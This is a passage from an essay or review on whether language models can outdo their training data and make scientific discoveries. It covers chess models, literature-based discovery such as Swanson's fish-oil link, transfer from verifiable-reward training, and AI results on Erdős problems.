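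To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only each game's moves and result as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against three strengths of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

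At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of around 1,500, better than any player they had learned from. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as expected from the proof.

Zhang and colleagues looked at where the weakest model's improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 23% to 30%. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position, but in some positions it rose by more than five. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably for most of the game and then blundering at a key moment. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is usually not a blunder.

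The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough. In positions that occurred often, the stronger players chose a narrower range of moves, so voting had fewer individual errors to remove. They say a 1,000-rated player can be thought of as a noisy 1,500-rated player, but a 1,500-rated player is not a noisy 2,000-rated one. With only three models, this explanation is plausible but not established. The result does suggest that voting stops improving play well below the best human level, since Zhang and colleagues rate even the weakest Stockfish setting they used at about 1,550.

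They also warn against taking the result as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. A majority vote can only choose an answer that some of the voters gave. Voting can still help with discovery indirectly, by removing errors and so raising the hit rate discussed in the last section. A long argument needs many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step argument about 12% of the time. If voting raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. The completed argument may be one that nobody has made before, even if many people could take each step.

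Voting reduces accuracy when the voters are usually wrong. If each of the three advisers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. This seriously limits the use of voting in science, where a discovery often contradicts what most experts believe.

### Learning whom to trust, and combining what they know

A model can draw on many writers in ways other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can outdo its sources and describe the training data each requires. They built an artificial world of facts about fictional people, places and things, so no model could have been trained on these facts before. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and wrote short paragraphs about them, and trained language models on those paragraphs.

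In the simplest case, called skill denoising, every expert writes about everything and makes independent errors. A model trained on 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, answered over 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because the experts make different errors. If 20 of the 100 give the right answer and the other 80 are split among dozens of wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

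Real people often share the same misconceptions, so their errors do not scatter like this. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than every expert if the people who know a subject write about it more than the people who don't. They call this skill selection. For two experts, a and b, the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a is how well expert a answers a question, g_a is a's share of the writing on that question, and E is the average over all test questions. The product is positive when the better expert also writes more. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so a model that learns the usual answer to a legal question mostly learns it from lawyers. In the experiments, a model reached near-perfect accuracy when trained on experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote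 about what they knew.

Skill selection explains how a language model can have a wider range of skills than any one person, but it does not produce discoveries, because at least one expert already knew each answer.

Abreu and colleagues therefore also tested questions that no single expert could answer. Suppose one expert knows where a certain person was born, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can say which river runs through the person's birthplace, but someone who knew both facts could. The researchers call success on such questions skill generalization. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts, together with up to 80,000 examples that combined facts known to a single expert. Then they asked it questions that required combining facts from different experts.

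The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. It got nearly all the single facts right, so most of its errors came from failing to combine facts it had learned. Rewording the paragraphs in more varied ways raised the score only to 37%.

Letting the model write out the intermediate step, here the town's name, raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns the problem into two questions that some expert could have answered.

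This result is relevant to Patel's question of why so much memorised knowledge had led to no discoveries. People who know both facts also seem to see the connection, but in this experiment storing facts and combining them were separate abilities. The model's ability to combine facts depended on how many examples of combining it had seen and on whether it could reason in writing. The model was small, but early tests by Abreu and colleagues suggested that a larger one would do only a little better when it had to answer without written reasoning.

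Their taxonomy also leaves out skill discovery, as they note. In skill discovery, which matters for science, a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had, rather than combining their existing abilities.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Long before language models, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, showed that published papers can contain a discovery that nobody has made. He called this undiscovered public knowledge. His best-known example, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which the blood supply to the fingers and toes shuts down, typically in the cold.

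*EpiphaNet* (Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues, 2010) describes how Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. He searched the medical literature on the syndrome and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their red blood cells did not bend easily. This led him to look through research on the properties of blood in general for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and he found that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Because fish oil changed the properties that were abnormal in the patients, he proposed that it might help them.

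Nobody had suggested this connection before, because the two groups of researchers did not read each other's work. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that Swanson found it by hand, by going through the titles of articles. He reasoned that if A is linked to B in one set of papers, and B is linked to C in another, then A may be linked to C.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College then tested fish oil in a trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew which. The researchers then cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the typical time rose from about 31 minutes to 46 after six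 weeks.

Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, benefited. In 5 of the 11 such patients who took fish oil, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack at one of the later visits, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Swanson cited the trial in a letter to the editor, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989), as support for his view that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge.

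The trial was small, and interest in the treatment faded. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers on both subjects. Three were about methods for searching the literature, one was the 1989 trial, and one found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a particular blood disorder. The connection was new and passed a first test, but it did not change medicine much. Swanson later proposed others, including a link between magnesium and migraine. According to Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, clinical researchers have independently confirmed much of his work.

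Swanson's procedure did not require him to be more intelligent than the researchers whose papers he read. He needed access to both literatures, a reason to look, and the judgement to recognise a promising link. A language model already has access, because its training data include both literatures.

Judgement is the harder part, as Wren showed by automating the whole procedure. He searched almost 13 million records from MEDLINE, the main database of medical articles, and linked two things if the same title or abstract mentioned both. This gave about 11 million links between some 113,000 genes, diseases, drugs and other items. Almost anything in such a network connects to almost anything else in two steps, because a few items, such as blood, have links to nearly everything. Wren then ranked everything connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when he counted shared links, and 1,512th when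 he gave more weight to links that were unlikely to be coincidence.

A laboratory working through Wren's list from the top would have had to run more than a thousand clinical trials before it reached fish oil. Swanson avoided this by judging that the properties of blood were a plausible cause and that a food might change them. Arrowsmith, the program that he and the researcher Neil Smalheiser later built to speed up the work, still relied on experts. Bekhuis reports that it used a list of several thousand uninformative words that people had compiled, and let users restrict the search to categories such as dietary factors.

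### Can a language model piece a fact together?

Swanson's readers could follow his reasoning on paper. It is harder to tell whether a language model makes such connections during training, because nobody can see what it has inferred until someone asks. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) describes an experiment that tested this. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337", then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 short examples, each giving the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away.

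One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as about 16,900 kilometres. The city could then be anywhere on a circle around Sydney, and it takes several distances to locate it. No single example contained enough information to identify the city, and none required the model to name it.

The researchers trained ten copies of the model and asked each one to name the cities. The question included no training examples, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On average it named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to pick out a typical food from a list whose other items came from neighbouring countries, giving the correct one a probability of 57%.

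Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the model probably worked out the locations during training, rather than storing the distances and working out the answer when asked. To test this, they put up to 200 of the examples directly into a question to a model without the extra training, and that model essentially failed on the cities.

The researchers found the same ability in other tasks. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could often tell whether the coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time, a distinction that takes at least 122 flips to make with 90% confidence. Other models, trained only on the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions, could write down the rule, even for unusual ones such as x + 883. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave both.

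The ability was unreliable, though, and models struggled with more complicated functions. When they had to apply one learned function to the result of another, they beat a simple baseline by only six percentage points. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that they trained the models on neat sets of examples about one subject, while the clues to a real discovery are scattered among millions of irrelevant documents.

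A further limit is that the answer was Paris, a city the model had read a great deal about. Recognising it from indirect evidence is easier than working out something that no text describes. The experiment shows that a model can draw a conclusion that none of its training examples contains and that nobody asked it to draw, which is an important part of what Swanson did. It does not show that a model can reach a conclusion that is new to everyone.

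### Picking out the connection worth testing

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchBench*, came closer to real science. They assume that most hypotheses combine a research question with a few pieces of knowledge from elsewhere, which they call inspirations. In their example, the standard method for training neural networks, the question was how to adjust a network with many layers and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus. They used a language model to extract the question, background, inspirations and main hypothesis from each of 1,386 papers from 2024, in 12 fields. Experts checked 62 of the results and found no problems in 82% and no serious problems in 92%.

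For each paper, a language model received the question and the titles and abstracts of 75 candidate papers, two or three of which were the true inspirations. The others ranged from closely related topics to entirely different disciplines. The model first narrowed the list to 15 and then to 3. Choosing at random would have kept 4% of the true inspirations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models tested, kept 45.65%.

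Liu and colleagues conclude that models have already picked up connections that scientists have not yet recognised. That may be so, but the test was easier than Swanson's task. Someone had already put the right papers on a list of 75, while a scientist looking for an idea has the whole literature to choose from. The models were good at discarding papers from distant fields, and their wrong choices were mostly papers close to the question. Favouring closely related papers helps on a test like this one, but Swanson's discovery depended on a link between unrelated literatures.

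Performance also levelled off as models grew. Meta's Llama kept 12% of the true inspirations with one billion parameters, 38% with eight billion, and 45% with 70 billion. None of the large models did much better than that. Liu and colleagues think that finding inspirations depends on a feel for the subject that models acquire in pretraining, and that later training in reasoning adds little. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the plateau may not hold for current ones.

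The benchmark also tested the judgement that Wren's network lacked. Models compared the true hypothesis with 15 plausible but wrong ones, two at a time. Many did little better than guessing, partly because they tended to choose whichever hypothesis came first. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the true one 81.59% of the time.

A model can usually prefer the true idea to a wrong one and still rank many wrong ideas above it when there are many candidates. Suppose a model prefers the true idea to each wrong one about 82% of the time, and there are 999 wrong ones. It will rank about 184 wrong ideas above the true one, so the true one will come around 185th. This ranking could greatly reduce the number of experiments a laboratory has to run, but it still leaves far more candidates than anyone could test in clinical trials. Even when all the facts are already in print, testing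 the possible connections takes more work than finding them.

### Wyeth and Demski on novel insights

The researcher Cole Wyeth argued in early 2025 that language models had never done anything important. He wrote that they had apparently memorised more than any human could, yet had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thought this was probably too strong and asked others for counterexamples.

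Demski's own example was a story he had heard second-hand. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model then explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different set-up, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had taken it from some website, but even knowing the details, he could not find it anywhere. Demski drew only a weak conclusion, that the model had combined loosely related pieces of chemistry into a good enough picture of cause and effect. He thought that models build a picture of the world from scattered information, and that this picture can contain insights that no text states. He cited the experiment with the unnamed cities as evidence, though he admitted that people already knew the answers in that case.

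Participants in the discussion offered other examples, and someone objected to each. One example was FunSearch's cap set of 512 points. A critic replied that the language model had only written programs for a larger system, and that nothing further seemed to have come of it.

Another example was a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. Language models suggested an interesting conjecture for it and found a clearer proof than the authors' own without having seen it. But the models also produced many wrong proofs, and the authors picked out the good one. Wyeth replied that people had proved the result first and that it might not have been new, though he conceded that the paper shifted his view slightly.

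A participant who defended the mathematics example pointed out that mathematicians do much of their thinking by producing half-formed ideas and throwing most of them away. When a model produces the ideas and a person rejects the bad ones, they divide work that one person normally does. If we credit the person with every insight until the model can do the whole job alone, the model's progress will look sudden even if it was gradual.

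Wyeth had also said that a proof of any open conjecture would change his mind, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. AI systems have since met that standard many times, most famously in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, so the claim that language models cannot produce new insights is no longer tenable. Even in 2025, "precisely zero" was an exaggeration by the definition of discovery used here, since FunSearch's result was new and anyone could check it, though Wyeth could fairly credit much of it to a search program.

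A proof of an existing conjecture does not necessarily meet Wyeth's broader standard, which was the production of conceptual knowledge. The proofs of 2026 also do not confirm Demski's explanation that the insight comes from what a model pieces together while learning to predict text, because the models that found them were also trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and many worked with a proof checker. To find out how much of the insight comes from pretraining alone, researchers would have to test models on discoveries made after their training data ends.

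## Do abilities learned in training carry over to unsolved problems?

A model can answer a question correctly because it has stored the answer or because it has learned a procedure that produces it. A table of sums up to 100 + 100 contains the answer to 47 + 36 but not to 4,712 + 3,608, while someone who has learned to add column by column can work out both. Transfer means using an ability learned on one set of problems to solve problems of another kind. An unsolved problem always requires some transfer, because there is no known answer to store.

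Correct answers to familiar questions don't show whether a model is remembering or reasoning. To tell the difference, researchers can disguise a familiar problem so that its name and wording no longer help, or use problems whose answers appeared only after the model's training data ended.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) had to say which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the known facts. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, and the researchers constructed the other two. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names in place, but 48% of the time, about chance, when the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless label. Its performance held up only on the relativity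 case, because it could recognise the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) even with the symbols renamed.

That looks like recall, but the names also helped with the two constructed cases, where accuracy was 83% with names and 25% without. The model could not have recalled those cases, so the ordinary meanings of the words probably helped too. With 12 attempts per case, the experiment is more useful as a warning about famous examples than as a measurement of reasoning.

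### Training on judgement and training on outcomes

What a model learns depends on what its developers reward. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, distinguishes two kinds of model in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026). Developers train knowledge-sharing models on human judgement and knowledge-creating models against real outcomes.

When human raters score a model's answers, the model learns to produce answers that the raters think are right. If a correct answer looks wrong to them, training makes it less likely. A verifier that runs a program or checks a proof rewards a correct answer even if people think it is wrong or nobody knew it in advance. Cunningham therefore expects a knowledge-sharing model to reach the limits of human expertise but rarely pass them, while a knowledge-creating model can extend them. He treats the distinction as a continuum, and most current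 models have had both kinds of training.

Asking a knowledge-sharing model a question once gives roughly the answer an expert would give, and asking again adds little. With a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth generating billions of words on a single problem if the solution is useful enough. Cunningham also thinks the distinction could explain why Patel saw no discoveries in early 2025, since training against real outcomes became much more common over the following months.

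Cunningham offers a more speculative reason why such abilities might carry over widely. Computer scientists have proved that a very large class of problems can be translated into one standard problem about satisfying logical constraints. He suggests that many other problems also reduce to at most a few dozen standard ones. Solving a new problem would then mean recognising which standard problem it matches and applying the best known method for that one. If he is right, progress on a standard problem would carry over to every problem that matches it. The idea fits scheduling and packing well, but it does little to explain discoveries that introduce a new concept, because they have no existing standard problem to match.

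### How far verifiable rewards carry

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards can teach a model general problem-solving habits as well as the answers to its training problems. If rewarded attempts at thousands of different problems often include testing a small case first, checking an intermediate result or giving up on a dead end, the model may pick up those habits and use them on otherwise unrelated problems.

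Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested this by further training a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles whose solutions must satisfy several constraints at once, without adding any mathematics problems. Given 32 attempts at each of a set of hard mathematics problems, the model solved 36% of them at least once, up from 16% before this training.

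To see what had carried over, Maniparambil and colleagues sorted the steps in the model's written reasoning into nine kinds and tracked how the model combined them. Imitating worked solutions to puzzles gave the model a repertoire of steps and accounted for about seven percentage points of the gain. Reinforcement learning then tended to narrow that repertoire, so the researchers gave extra reward for unusual correct solutions, which helps keep repeated attempts varied. The model had already been trained on plenty of mathematics, so the puzzles may have taught it to use that knowledge rather than added to it.

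*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) separates the effects of imitation and reinforcement more clearly. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples, cases that show a general claim to be false, and used a program to check each one. They then tested the model on standard mathematics questions of a different kind. On one set of 500, the original model scored 13%, the model trained by imitation scored 55%, and the model that also had reinforcement learning scored 65%. Most of the first gain came from learning to write answers in the expected format. The researchers therefore attribute the transfer to reinforcement learning, which added about ten points of the total gain of about fifty.

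Transfer between fields also depends on its direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained in one field and tested in another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other field, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training in other fields never raised the minimum for mathematics, and training on database queries lowered it by four points. This does not contradict the puzzle result, because the two studies measured different things. A model can become able to solve more hard problems at least once in 32 attempts without becoming more reliable on a single attempt.

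*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) poses a greater difficulty for Cunningham's distinction. The researchers varied the training questions and the source of reward separately. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting what people would prefer. Training on ordinary chat questions with a reward model improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. But training with a verifier produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever the training questions.

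If imitated human judgement works nearly as well as a verifier, contact with real outcomes may matter less than Cunningham thinks, but the experiment used small models and benchmark questions that people had already solved. Human judgement is a good guide to the truth on such questions, so the limit that concerns Cunningham doesn't arise. The experiment does suggest that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from drawing out abilities the models already had from pretraining. Practice on checkable problems also carried over poorly to questions with no single right answer, which is bad news for fields without a verifier.

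### Missing mass and facts seen once

Testing a model on results first published after its training data ended is cleaner than using benchmarks, because the model cannot have memorized those results. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to examine what kind of training data makes a model better at finding new results.

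Their theory starts from an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher records ten birds: six sparrows, two robins, one wren and one owl. The method estimates the probability that the next bird will belong to a species not yet on the list by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of birds, which here gives 2/10, or 20%. Many single sightings suggest that there are more species still to see. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet seen the missing mass.

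Uzunoglu and colleagues apply this to facts. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training examples. In their materials experiment, they count combinations of chemical elements in the same way. If one of four training examples contains iron and oxygen and the other three contain silicon and oxygen, only the iron and oxygen combination appears once, so the rate is 1/4. If each combination appears twice, the rate is zero, although the data contain the same two combinations.

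Earlier work by Kalai and Vempala had linked the monofact rate to hallucination, which is when a model states falsehoods as if they were true. They showed that a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data must produce falsehoods at about the monofact rate or more. But their theory treated every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no chance of a discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a frontier of candidate statements that the data make plausible without settling. Each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true. Let M be the monofact rate, c the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data, and ρ the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Leaving out small correction terms, the expected share D of its output that consists of discoveries satisfies

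α(1 − ρ)(M − c) ≤ D ≤ β(M + c)

With M = 20%, c = 0, ρ = 50%, α = 10% and β = 50%, between 1% and 10% of the output would be discoveries. If every candidate on the frontier has a 10% chance of being true, the model also produces nine falsehoods there for each discovery, so it still needs a verifier.

The researchers tested the theory on two models whose training data ended in mid-2024. In the materials task, a model received a set of elements, some target properties and a description of the crystal with its composition removed, and had to name the exact formula. The researchers trained the models further on the November 2024 version of a database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. In a second task, the models had to find the single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would produce a given level of gene activity in three cell types.

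They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same. In both tasks, a higher rate led to more correct answers, whether the model had one attempt or 16. The trend held when they allowed more reasoning, which raised the scores, and when they kept the variety of the data fixed. It disappeared when they trained the materials model on the same examples three or five times over, which tends to make models memorise.

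The correct answers were rediscoveries by the definition used here, because chemists had already recorded the formulas. They are still good evidence that the models did more than look up stored answers. The test counted only exact matches with the recorded formula, so it may have missed some valid ideas.

The transfer results were much weaker. A model trained only on the DNA task did badly on materials, whatever its monofact rate. Adding DNA data with many monofacts to the materials training helped, and at the highest monofact rate, a model trained on the mixture did slightly better than one trained on materials data alone. The ability to find new results in one science carried over to another only when the model had also trained in the second science.

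### Problems solved by a different route

Models may be able to do more with their general knowledge than training on specific examples suggests. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) gave models research problems without further training or internet access. They took 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and had a model rewrite each paper's summary as a problem without its solution. A model then proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism, usually using five or six model calls in total.

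The judge, gpt-oss-120b, was the same language model that had written the best system's proposals. It rated more than 70% of them as feasible and complete, but at most 19% matched the method in the published paper. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving the problems rather than recalling solutions.

That conclusion is too strong, because a proposal can differ from the published method and still be a standard technique from the training data. In one of the study's examples, the published paper used ideas from models of the brain to make a network's confidence more reliable. Both language models instead proposed well-established statistical methods, which counted as different even though they weren't new. The results also depend on the judging model, since switching to another one raised the best system's success rate from 74% to 84%.

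Mishra and colleagues also asked 20 AI researchers to compare model proposals with human ones for problems from the 2026 conference, without telling them which was which. Leaving out ties, the researchers thought the model's proposal solved the problem better in 73.5% of comparisons and was more original in 65.2%. They saw no clear difference in feasibility. But the researchers often disagreed with one another, and nobody built or tested the proposed systems.

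Both models missed the published solution to one problem, which was how to speed up AI agents that carry out their steps one after another. The solution borrowed from computer processors, which guess the next instruction, start on it early and discard the work if the guess was wrong. The models instead proposed ordinary software improvements, such as saving earlier results for reuse. They knew how processors work but did not connect that knowledge to the problem. Both did find the central idea of another paper, which stayed within its field by extending a known type of memory network to a curved space.

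Mishra and colleagues think this is a general boundary, and that models combine methods well within a field but fail when a solution needs a distant analogy. They give few worked examples, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the boundary may have moved. But it is consistent with the DNA and materials experiment, and with earlier models' difficulty in identifying links between unrelated papers.

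### Models trained only on old text

A model with a recent training cut-off can be tested on only a year or two of later discoveries, whereas one trained only on text from before 1931 could be tested on nearly a century of them. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. Modern ideas can shape an answer even when the question doesn't mention them.

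The best-known such model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. For comparison, they also trained an otherwise identical model on modern web pages.

In one test, Levine and colleagues checked whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to write Python programs. They put a few example programs in each question and gave the model 100 attempts. Its correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In its best result, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one that decodes it. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests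 some understanding of inverse operations. The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly as they got larger.

The model had no Python to remember, so the result is a modest but real case of transfer. It also shows that such models are far from being able to do research. Part of the weakness comes from the many mistakes computers make when they transcribe old print. Models trained on the raw transcriptions learned only about 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and cleaning up the errors raised this to about 70%.

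Keeping out later text is also difficult, because an old book may include a modern introduction or footnote. Talkie had picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to detect such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measure how improbable a model rates a description of each event, and the improbability should rise for events after the cut-off. They also ask the model about those later events, and a correct answer suggests a leak.

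Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find a breakthrough such as general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He said a system that succeeded would have artificial general intelligence, by which he means all the abilities that people have. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes assessing AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

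A success would be strong evidence of transfer, provided that nothing had leaked. A failure would be hard to interpret at present. In September 2026 *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. Talkie can barely write one line of Python and will not derive a theory of gravity, so its failure would reveal little about the limits of language models in general. Stronger modern models cannot take the test because their training data includes the answer, and the disguise experiment suggests that they would recognise it from the equations alone.

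What researchers ask the model would also matter. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so asking a model to develop that idea would give it a large part of the solution. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that the hard part is forming general relativity's starting assumptions rather than deducing their consequences. Forming them takes abduction, proposing an explanation for a surprising fact. On this view, a model that worked out the theory from assumptions chosen by the researchers would have done the easier part.

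### The Novelty Horizon and invented measurements

Some researchers think that language models, as currently built, cannot carry their abilities over to new science. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, say that a task lies beyond a model's novelty horizon if it requires an answer outside the range spanned by the training examples, cause-and-effect reasoning that the model has not learned, or information from after the training data ended. They argue that larger models and better prompts cannot remove this limit.

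Their evidence comes from a short circuit protected by diodes, components that let current flow mainly one way. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would produce voltage and current measurements, first giving it basic facts about the circuit and then the full experimental procedure. They compared the results with real measurements.

The invented data fit Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) too closely. Sensors measure voltage and current separately, each with small errors, so real readings never fit the law exactly. The typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the experiment but about 5 × 10^−17 ohms in the invented data. That is the size of a computer's rounding errors, because the program had calculated one quantity from the others. With the full procedure, the model produced only voltages below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves simply, and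 missed the range where the diodes change its behaviour.

This is a failure of understanding, because a careful student writing the same simulation would add separate errors to the two readings. It is also a good reason never to accept a model's output as experimental data. But producing raw measurements is an unfair test of discovery. The errors of a particular sensor on a particular day are facts about the apparatus, and no physicist could write them down without running the experiment. A scientist who made them up would be committing fraud. Discovery usually consists of proposing an explanation or a candidate and then checking it against real measurements.

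The definition of the horizon is also too broad to support the conclusion. A computer represents a text as hundreds or thousands of numbers, and in that many dimensions nearly every new text falls outside the range spanned by earlier examples, including ordinary texts that models handle well. The condition about dates fits the evidence poorly too, since Uzunoglu's models named formulas that entered the database after their training data ended. Kimuya and colleagues partly allow for this by applying the condition only when new results depart from past patterns, but then nobody can tell whether a task lies beyond the horizon until the results are known.

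Kimuya and colleagues recommend several remedies, including connecting language models to physical simulators. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve already do something similar by using a program to test the model's ideas. Kimuya and colleagues would not call such a combination a pure language model, so their objection does not count against these systems' discoveries.

### Generic prompts from non-specialists

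If a general model's abilities carry over to unsolved problems, a person with no expertise should sometimes be able to use it to make a discovery. Cunningham and Nate Rush collected reports of such discoveries for METR in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026).

Months before the November proof, Anthropic announced a result on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic also reported that engineers with no formal security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find serious software flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack in the morning. Hiverge, a company that set a speed record for training an image-recognition program, said that expertise in the field was no longer necessary for breakthroughs.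 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve could work on large classes of problems "without requiring extensive expert supervision for each new problem".

All of these statements come from the systems' developers, who benefit if people believe that anyone can use the systems. The claim about AlphaEvolve seems to conflict with the study in which its expert users spent many months working out suitable scores. METR mostly leaves the interpretation open but warns that a generic prompt can hide expertise used "in choosing problems, in training, and in verifying solutions".

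Sumner could ask for progress on the Riemann hypothesis in one sentence because mathematicians had already posed the problem. Claude had also learned from proofs that mathematicians wrote and from training problems that its developers selected. Security is a good field for non-specialists because an engineer can check an attack by running it and seeing whether it breaks into the program. A non-specialist with a long mathematical argument and no proof checker couldn't tell whether to believe it.

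The reports are still evidence of transfer. Nobody guided the model through the mathematics or the code, so the specialist knowledge it used must have come from its training. In each of METR's examples, however, specialists had already decided what would count as success, whether that was a theorem, a better score, a working attack or a faster time.

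## What have AI systems discovered, and how did they compare with people at the time?

In 2025, the typical AI result in mathematics was a slightly better score on a problem whose solutions people already had a way to score. For example, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and saw small improvements on 23. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the area might have found any one of these improvements with a few months' work, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

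By the end of 2026, AI systems had answered questions that whole fields had failed to answer for decades. This began with the problems of Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In January, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and a friend used two AI systems to produce the first autonomous solution to an open Erdős problem, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. Four months later, an AI system solved one of the problems Erdős had valued most.

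### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven. Nobody knows the exact maximum for large n, so mathematicians study how fast it grows.

Erdős got his lower bound from a square grid. With a spacing of 1, each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/5 it has 12, because three steps across and four steps up cover a distance of 1 (3² + 4² = 5²), and so do five steps in a straight line. Finer spacings can give more neighbours, but if the grid is too fine for its number of points, most of those neighbours fall outside it. The best spacing gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does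 essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

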